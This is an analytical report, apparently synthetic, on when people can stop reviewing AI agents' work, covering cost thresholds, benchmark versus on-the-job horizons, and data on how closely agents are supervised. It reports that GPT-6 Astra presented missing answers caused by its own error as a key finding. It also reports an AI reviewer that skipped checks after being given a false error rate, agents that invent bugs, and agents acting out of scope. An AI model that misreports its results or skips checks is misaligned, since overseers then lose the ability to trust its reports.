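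Some supervisors will review only the tasks on which the agent reports a problem. For them, reliable reporting of failures helps about as much as a large gain in ability. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and reports nine in ten of its failures, 98.9% of the tasks it reports as successes were in fact successful. That is high enough to stop reviewing those tasks when a failure would cost $5,000. If the agent reports only half of its failures, the figure falls to 94.7%, which is too low.

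False reassurance can mislead AI reviewers too. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure got through when the instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer mostly checked nothing, so a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then made no checks.

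As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, and whether to use the agent at all becomes more important than whether to review its work. With p at 99%, d at 80% and L at $1 million, a reviewed task still has an expected cost of $2,050. If the work is worth $400, nobody should give it to the agent, with or without review. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (2026) proves more generally that once the possible loss is large enough, the best choice is to abstain, whatever the result of an imperfect check.

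Rare disasters can therefore determine the threshold even for ordinary work. Experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If each of those cost $1 million, they alone would raise the average loss to $30,000 per failure and the threshold for a $50 review to 99.8%. The study's estimates of savings exclude such losses.

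### Reviewing a sample

Deming's all-or-none rule fails if unreviewed errors make one another worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose later actions build on its earlier ones, so that the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions nobody reviews. The cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions if the harm from a single unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92% of them if that harm is 80% of the cost. Under Deming's rule, there would be no review in either case.

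Sampling can also reveal whether the agent has changed. Suppose a supervisor reviews one result in ten and catches 80% of the failures among them. If an update raises the agent's failure rate from 1% to 5%, the supervisor will take 250 tasks on average to catch a failure, and about a dozen will have occurred by then. Reviewing every result would cut the average to 25 tasks. A small sample therefore protects adequately against a sudden decline only where a dozen failures are tolerable.

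### Two tasks of equal length

Two hypothetical tasks would each take a person eight hours. The first is to convert a company's old internal reports to a new format. The originals remain available, so an error costs perhaps $300 in staff time. The second is to change the program that calculates customers' bills, where an error costs $20,000 in refunds and complaints. Reviewing the work on either task takes a little over two hours and costs $108.

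An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds at about 79% of eight-hour benchmark tasks. If it succeeds as often at these two tasks, review prevents an average loss of about $50 on the converted reports, which is less than the review costs, and about $3,400 on the billing program. The company should let the agent convert reports unsupervised, since review of that task costs more than it saves once the agent's success rate exceeds 55%. It should keep reviewing the agent's billing code until the success rate there reaches 99.3%.

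A good test could change the second answer even if the agent doesn't improve. The company might run last year's orders through the new program and compare each bill with the one it sent. If that comparison catches 99% of failures, about 0.3% of the versions that pass are still wrong, which is below the 0.7% at which human review stops paying. Legal advice that takes a lawyer eight hours has no such archive of correct answers, so a lawyer would still need to read the agent's advice, even with the same success rate and the same possible loss.

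## Do agents do as well on real work as on benchmark tasks?

The two eight-hour examples above assume that an agent succeeds on the job as often as on benchmark tasks of the same length. OpenAI, Google and the research institute Epoch AI have published evidence from their own staff's work, where agents do much worse than expected from their benchmark horizons. If the tasks agents can handle are 30 times shorter on the job than on benchmarks, that length must double about five times to reach their current benchmark level. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, this would take a year and a half.

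### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study dated 18 November that follows a September report of the same name. The study covers the tasks OpenAI's researchers give coding agents in their normal work.

No scoring program exists for most of these tasks. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If failures on vague tasks are harder to recognise than code that doesn't run, leaving out the uncertain cases makes agents look better than they are.

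EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison.

| Human task time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two points are just enough to draw METR's success curve. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

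| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Horizon ratio | 4 | 8 |

The best recent models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, 18 times the October figure. The 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, slower than the benchmark trend.

The 80% horizon hardly grew, but it is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it lies far below both bands. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. The 50% horizon would change by only about 8 minutes.

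Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On the October curve, task length would have to grow 39-fold to lower success from 79% to 25%. If the monitoring tasks were shorter, that may explain part of the difference in success.

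OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers delegated only inference code in March and had switched 39% of their tasks to monitoring by October. At the two success rates above, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved.

The success rates could also understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work than before, and that work may have been harder than other tasks in the same length band.

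### Google's figures and Epoch AI's trial

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Agents are automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own research, saying that humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

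The writer Ramez Naam has calculated 80% horizons from both companies' data. Naam's published ratios imply horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and about 12 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from the company's two bands.

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its staff do work such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from five kinds of this work and graded the results by Epoch's standards for its employees. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

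Epoch counts a score of 65% as a failure because it would reject or send back such work from an employee. An agent that meets most requirements may also rarely meet all of them. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten in 80% of attempts, it would have to meet each one about 98% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the true figures are less extreme.

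A supervisor could easily have missed one of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

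The choice of tasks somewhat understates AI's performance. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model masters, agents could take over much of the staff's work while still failing every task left in the trial.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

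Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to the time horizon that METR would be expected to measure, then divides the resulting 80% horizon by the one found inside the company.

| Benchmark-based 80% horizon | Divided by OpenAI's internal horizon | Divided by Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from ECI, for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
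| Converted from ECI, for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The first row gives the best estimate of the real-work gap because it compares the same model on benchmarks and on the job. The benchmark figure in the last row is for the best models available on 1 September, which the companies' staff may not have been using. If the internal horizons are the same in both rows, the choice of benchmark model alone changes the gap by a factor of about four. A forecaster who projects the horizon of the best models and divides by 133 would count the delay before staff adopt those models as part of the real-work gap.

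Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either benchmark-based forecast predicts. The success rates for March and October support this. Over those seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.9-fold, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and 1.3-fold at 80%. The gap therefore widened about 1.5-fold at 50% and threefold at 80%. The 80% horizons are uncertain, though, and the threefold figure would fall to less than twofold if the October success rate on longer tasks were three points lower.

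### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections to the comparison: that ECI might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible.

A model's overall score on an index that covers many fields can overstate or understate its ability in one of them. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A conversion from the overall score therefore reflects mathematical ability that most of METR's software tasks don't require.

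The gap is still there without the index. METR's own tasks imply an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The more pessimistic estimate of 4 hours is 20 times as long as OpenAI's. The choice of index could therefore change Naam's figure by a factor of about two, but it could hardly explain a factor of 33.

The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle because the company has not released comparable data. Its public models are not far ahead. Fable 5.1 scores two points below Astra on the overall index (164) and three points above it on software (167). Fable 5.2 also failed Epoch's trial.

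Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, based partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can't be converted into a time horizon because it doesn't include how often Claude succeeded.

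The third objection could change the estimate most. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a hopeless idea work. Such a task counts as a failure no matter how capable the agent is.

The next table shows how the October horizons would change if a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks in both bands was impossible and those tasks were excluded. The last column compares the 80% horizon with the benchmark figure of 8 hours.

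| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Real-work gap at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 29 |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 18 |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 11 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 6 |

Nobody has published the true share of everyday requests that are faulty. Even professionally prepared tasks can be. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. A similar share of everyday requests could conceivably be faulty. That would remove most of the gap, but an agent's 80% horizon on real work would still be several times shorter than on METR's tasks.

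Impossible tasks also matter to a supervisor who is deciding whether to stop reviewing an agent's work. The agent does little harm if it reports that it can't find the bug, but inventing a bug and changing working code can do as much harm as any other failure.

### Why results on the job are worse

Automatic scoring is one reason agents do better on benchmarks than on real work. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified patches, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. If they rejected half at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would have only 50% of its patches accepted. It would then have no 80% horizon by the maintainers' standard, so no single factor could convert a benchmark horizon into a real one.

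This problem is probably smaller for current agents than the study suggests, because they are newer than the agents it tested and can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. But those revisions depend on a maintainer's review, so they make the agent more useful without making it ready for unsupervised deployment.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Besides automatic scoring, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites four differences that METR lists. In these tasks, agents never have to coordinate or compete with others, rarely have to use a limited resource efficiently, and can usually recover from a single mistake. The environment also changes little unless the agent acts.

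METR broke these differences down into 16 factors and used them to score the messiness of each task that takes a minute or longer. No model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. The figure is from early 2025, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so it doesn't show how well current agents handle messy tasks.

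Results from a newer benchmark, ORGWorld, suggest that the best agents can now handle some kinds of messy work. The benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which agents' responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

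An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed at about 78% of nine-hour tasks on METR's scale, only slightly more than Fable's result. The comparison is loose because a workday contains many duties rather than one nine-hour task. But if changing duties and office rules were the main cause of a thirtyfold gap, even the best agent should have failed almost every day.

Missing context may explain more of the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues from METR's own code, because the maintainers already knew the project. Witkin adds that METR watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

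The real-work gap may therefore come partly from comparing two different measures of human time. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to how long researchers who know the project take, a task it estimates at two hours could take a METR contractor 10 to 36 hours, or 5 to 18 times as long. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 would leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times.

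An employer who measures tasks by how long they take employees still needs the full factor of 33 to predict which ones an agent can do. But the smaller factor would mean that agents are not much worse at real work than at benchmark tasks, and that the main error is treating METR's hours as an employee's hours. OpenAI could test this by timing a few experienced outside programmers on some of its researchers' tasks.

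Agents are also weak at judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's November update, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

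According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers made the same complaint in interviews for the November study, criticising the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakness may therefore be shrinking, at least in research.

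Training may explain why the gap has widened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including METR's 50% horizon. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures.

All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily fail to show a change in pace.

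Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, so if training improves performance on those tasks fastest, benchmark horizons will keep growing faster than horizons on real work. A forecaster who divides the benchmark trend by a fixed factor of 33 would then predict unsupervised deployment too early.

### When task length hardly predicts success

A time horizon is useful only if agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that how long a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, but the 2026 "Rising Tides" study found only a weak relationship between task length and success across ordinary jobs.

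Both findings can be right. In software, a longer task usually involves more steps that depend on one another, so an error has more chances to ruin the result. In other jobs, a task may take a long time just because there is a lot of it. Writing forty routine property descriptions might take an estate agent two days, while judging whether a buyer will back out takes ten minutes and may be much harder for an AI model.

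A weak relationship means a flat success curve, with a low value of b. The following example compares two invented agents that both succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks. One has a slope typical of METR's data (b = 0.583, which gives a horizon ratio of 5.2), and the other has a much flatter curve (b = 0.1).

| | Typical METR slope | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 83% | 65% |
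| Success on 1-hour tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 21% | 53% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 47% |
| 50% horizon | 1 hour 37 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 4 seconds |

The agent with the flat curve has a 50% horizon ten times as long and an 80% horizon almost 300 times shorter. Neither horizon describes it well, because its success rate stays near 50% or 60% on tasks that take anywhere from 15 minutes to a working week.

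Its horizon would also be very unstable. Raising success on one-hour tasks from 60% to 62.4% would double every horizon on the flat curve but lengthen those on the typical curve by only 13%. A few faulty tasks in the sample could have the same effect, so a forecaster might mistake noise for several months of progress.

For work with a flat curve, projecting the success rate for each kind of task makes more sense than projecting a horizon. People would also stop reviewing tasks in a different order. With a typical METR slope, they would stop reviewing short tasks first and long ones years later. With a flat curve, long and short tasks of the same kind would become reliable at nearly the same time, so people would choose which to stop reviewing first largely by how bad a failure would be.

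OpenAI's data lie between these two cases but have moved towards the flat case. The b calculated from its two bands fell from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October because success rose more on the longer tasks. This also made the internal 50% horizon grow much faster than the 80% horizon. Two bands are too few to tell whether the curve will keep flattening.

### Can benchmarks understate what agents are worth?

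Benchmarks can also make agents look less useful than they are. METR's agents, like its contractors, start with no knowledge of the project. A company can give its agent the project's documents and a record of earlier decisions. An agent that reads these in a few minutes may overcome part of a newcomer's disadvantage.

Benchmarks also leave out help during the task. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without intervention. In its September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in a six-hour task can still save most of a day. Partial results are also useful, since a person can often fix a draft that meets 65% of Epoch's requirements faster than they could write a new one.

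Users can also choose tasks that agents do well. A research team that delegated monitoring to agents and handled inference code itself would see a success rate near 79%, although the same agents succeed at under half of two-to-four-hour tasks overall.

These are good reasons to expect people to use agents widely while their 80% horizon on real work is still measured in minutes, but weaker reasons to expect people to stop reviewing that work. At a success rate of 79%, a $50 review that catches 80% of failures pays for itself if an uncaught failure would cost more than about $300. A problem that an agent overlooks in a large training run can easily waste more than $300 of computing time, so even OpenAI's best-performing kind of delegated work would usually still need review.

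## How much agent work already runs without review, and what sets the pace?

The review-cost rule shows when people should stop checking agents' work, but they may stop earlier or later. No organisation publishes how many agent results take effect without review. AI companies' usage records and outside surveys cover related behaviour, such as how long an agent runs before a person steps in.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

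Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other companies built on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

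Turn length measures run time, so it is a weak indicator of how hard the work was. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent that asks fewer questions has longer turns without being any more capable. A long turn can also end in a review. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

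By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If interruptions were independent, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 85% of 20-turn sessions, and a new user in 64%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions beforehand to watching the run and stepping in when necessary.

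That conclusion may overstate how much people change. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start.

The agent also starts some checks itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval for an action. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), so better project documentation might reduce interruptions even if the model stayed the same.

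Anthropic can see individual actions by agents that other companies have built, but not whole runs. It had Claude classify nearly a million of these actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes labeled an action as involving a person when nobody was involved, so at least 27% of the actions had no human involvement.

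That 27% doesn't measure how much work agents do unsupervised, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the result later or whether an action was only part of a test. Counting actions also gives extra weight to coding agents, which make many small edits.

The 0.8% figure also looks less reassuring over a whole run. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, since some agents send emails all day and others never do.

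A person took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. Either way, people supervise individual steps least on the tasks where agents are most likely to fail, so checking the final result matters more.

### How much agents run at OpenAI

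In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of run time each) per human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. By October the organisation averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. If the two figures are comparable, agent run time per researcher doubled about every 2.3 months.

Spending grew faster still. The median researcher used just over $600 of computation a day in August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A switch to more expensive models could explain part of that increase.

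*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August ratio as three days of research output per human day, but the ratio measures run time, not output.

OpenAI's intervention data come closer to measuring supervision. In the September report, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agent finished the rest alone, but a researcher may still have read the result before using it.

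Researchers can't be reading everything their agents produce. At 5.7 agent-workdays, each researcher's agents run for about 46 hours a day. Spending eight hours a day on checking would allow about 10 minutes for each hour of run time, and spending two hours would allow less than 3. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval study took 27% as long to judge a piece of work as to do it. Even if agents did only as much work in an hour as a person does, checking at that rate would take over 12 hours a day.

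Much of this output may never need review, because failed attempts and discarded drafts have no effect. So the figures show that people don't read most of the agents' activity, but not how many of the results they rely on go unread.

Epoch AI studied accepted changes to the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced accepted changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work. At GDPval's rate, reviewing one such day's changes would take about six and a half hours. But those 24 hours can be the total for many small changes, and we can't tell from the record of an accepted change how carefully anyone read it.

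A better measure would count the runs whose results nobody read. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* takes a step toward this by combining records of Claude Code runs with activity on GitHub, where many teams store and review their code.

### What companies and developers report

Surveys cover a wider range of workplaces but rely on self-reports. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Daily use of agents at work had grown from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37%, but 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from changing systems without approval.

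*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the survey that comes closest to measuring unsupervised deployment. In August, the news site VentureBeat asked 140 readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live systems after automated checks alone.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% |
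| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 35% |
| Do not deploy autonomous agents | 16% |
| Unsure | 2% |

The 27% comes from 140 self-selected respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The figure is also a share of organisations, not of work, so a company that lets one agent correct spelling on its help pages counts as much as one that lets agents update its whole website.

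Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing unreviewed changes or building towards them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The August survey included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but among those people alone, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%.

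The 75% and 56% include companies that only planned to allow releases without review as well as those that already did, so the fall may reflect dropped plans rather than a return to review. Different people also answered each month, so a 19-point change in four weeks is weak evidence of a trend.

Other surveys ask broader questions. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. Such AI may still need approval before important actions. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 developers how much of their code was written entirely by agents. It found that manual coding was disappearing quickly, although some developers had not fully switched to agents. Developers can still review agent-written code, so the survey doesn't measure how much of it went live unread.

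### Proofs that a computer checks

Agents have also completed very large projects in which a computer did most of the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days.

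One person could not have followed this work line by line. If two dozen agents ran day and night for 11 days, they would run for a total of more than 6,000 hours. A researcher working ten hours a day would have about one minute to review each of those hours.

The proof checker made this possible because it rejects any step that does not follow. Suppose a proof has 1,000 parts and an agent gets each part right half the time. The whole proof would almost certainly contain errors without a checker, but with one, the agents can retry each part until it passes, which takes about 2,000 attempts on average if the attempts are independent. A part that the agents can never prove would still stop them, so someone would have to break it down differently.

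People still chose the theorems and directed the agents. They had also supplied most of the mathematical ideas, since both projects translated existing proofs. Axiom's agents did expose errors in the published proofs, but most were minor.

Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the classification of finite simple groups requires definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. That leaves more to check, though still far less than the 15,000 pages of the proof.

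Without such checks, errors in mathematics can go unnoticed until after release. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In a complete formal proof, the checker would reject a step with a sign error of that kind.

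Agents did most of the work on these two proofs without human review, so the projects are good evidence that agents can work for weeks without close human checking. That evidence applies only when a program can test each piece and people can state the goal exactly, and most office work meets neither condition.

### Does practice lag capability or run ahead of reliability?

Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could have run for longer. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

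Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It notes that the two are not directly comparable, but a rough conversion is possible if we assume how fast the agent works.

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Human task time covered in 42 minutes |
|---|---|
| Equal | 42 minutes |
| Twice as fast | 1 hour 24 minutes |
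| Five times as fast | 3 hours 30 minutes |

METR's January estimate gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about an hour at the usual ratio between the two. If the agent worked two to five times as fast as a person, the longest turns covered more human work than it could do reliably (its 80% horizon) but less than it could do half the time (its 50% horizon). Even at five times human speed, the median turn of 45 seconds covers less than four minutes of human work, far below both horizons.

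The gap between METR's tasks and real work further weakens the case for an overhang. If horizons on real work were only a fifth as long as on METR's tasks, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would have been about an hour. The longest turns would then have exceeded that horizon too, provided the agent worked more than one and a half times as fast as a person.

The growth rates also differ between measures.

| Measure | Change | Time to double |
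|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks | About 40 hours in November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, March to October 2026 | 5 months |
| Longest turns in Claude Code | 25 to 45 minutes, October 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Agent run time per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 to 5.7 workdays, August to October 2026 | 2.3 months |
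| Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 to 3.3, August to December 2025 | Halved every 5.6 months |
| Organisations allowing or planning unreviewed changes | 75% to 56%, July to August 2026 | Fell |

The amount of agent work grew fastest, but a researcher can increase run time by starting more agents at once, without trusting each one more. The longest turns kept pace with horizons for three months and then shortened. Answers to the survey question about unreviewed changes moved in the opposite direction. A forecaster who treated growth in run time as growth in unsupervised deployment would therefore expect such deployment much too early.

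Evidence also suggests that some organisations have stopped checking too soon. Plumb reports that in the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release had seen at least one system pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports similar experience with agents that went beyond what their owners intended. The consultancy EY (2026) found that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their deployment of autonomous systems.

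But these surveys count organisations with at least one failure, not failures per task. A company with one failure in ten thousand releases gives the same answer as one with a failure every week. EY also advises companies on such controls, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

A failure also doesn't prove that skipping review was a mistake. The review-cost rule allows unreviewed work even from a fairly unreliable agent if failures do little damage, and the companies that release changes without review say they do so for low-risk work. Whether companies are skipping review before agents are reliable enough depends on how much damage those failures do, which none of these surveys measured.

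The case for a lag is strongest in software, where people can test and compare results before release. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, the evidence mainly shows that people could check less often during a run, not that they could stop reading the results.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

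Human attention limits review even where everyone agrees that it is worthwhile. Suppose each agent works for a time R and then waits while a person spends a time S checking its work. The number of agents one person can keep busy is:

N = 1 + R / S

With 45-minute runs and 15-minute checks, one person can supervise four agents. If runs lengthened to 90 minutes and checks still took 15, the same person could supervise seven.

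Checks are unlikely to stay that short, because a longer run produces more to read. If a check takes 27% as long as a person would need to do the work, and the agent works v times as fast as a person, then S is 0.27 · v · R. The length of the run cancels out:

N = 1 + 1 / (0.27 · v)

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Agents one person can keep busy with full review |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.7 |
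| Twice as fast | 2.9 |
| Five times as fast | 1.7 |

Longer horizons therefore do not increase the number of agents whose work one person can fully review, and faster agents reduce it. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI. One person could keep four agents busy all day and fully review their work only if the agents were at most about 1.2 times as fast as a person. Peaks may be brief, and OpenAI's September figures included subagents, whose work a researcher may see only in combined form. Still, a person who runs many fast agents has to leave some of them waiting or check their work less thoroughly.

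Step-by-step approval becomes impractical even sooner. Anthropic reports in a later study, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for permission once a minute, the average user would face 1,200 decisions a week, and few people could think carefully about each one.

Companies may also reduce the number of people available to check agents' work. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team made that cut and its agents ran as much as before, October's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher would rise to 9.5.

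This pressure can lead to unsupervised deployment even if no one decides to allow it. A company may require review of every result when its reviewers have time to read only a third of them. A forecaster who relied on the company's policy would then be wrong about when unsupervised work began.

### Legal duties and liability

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The developer must design the system so that a person can monitor it, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign the oversight to competent people.

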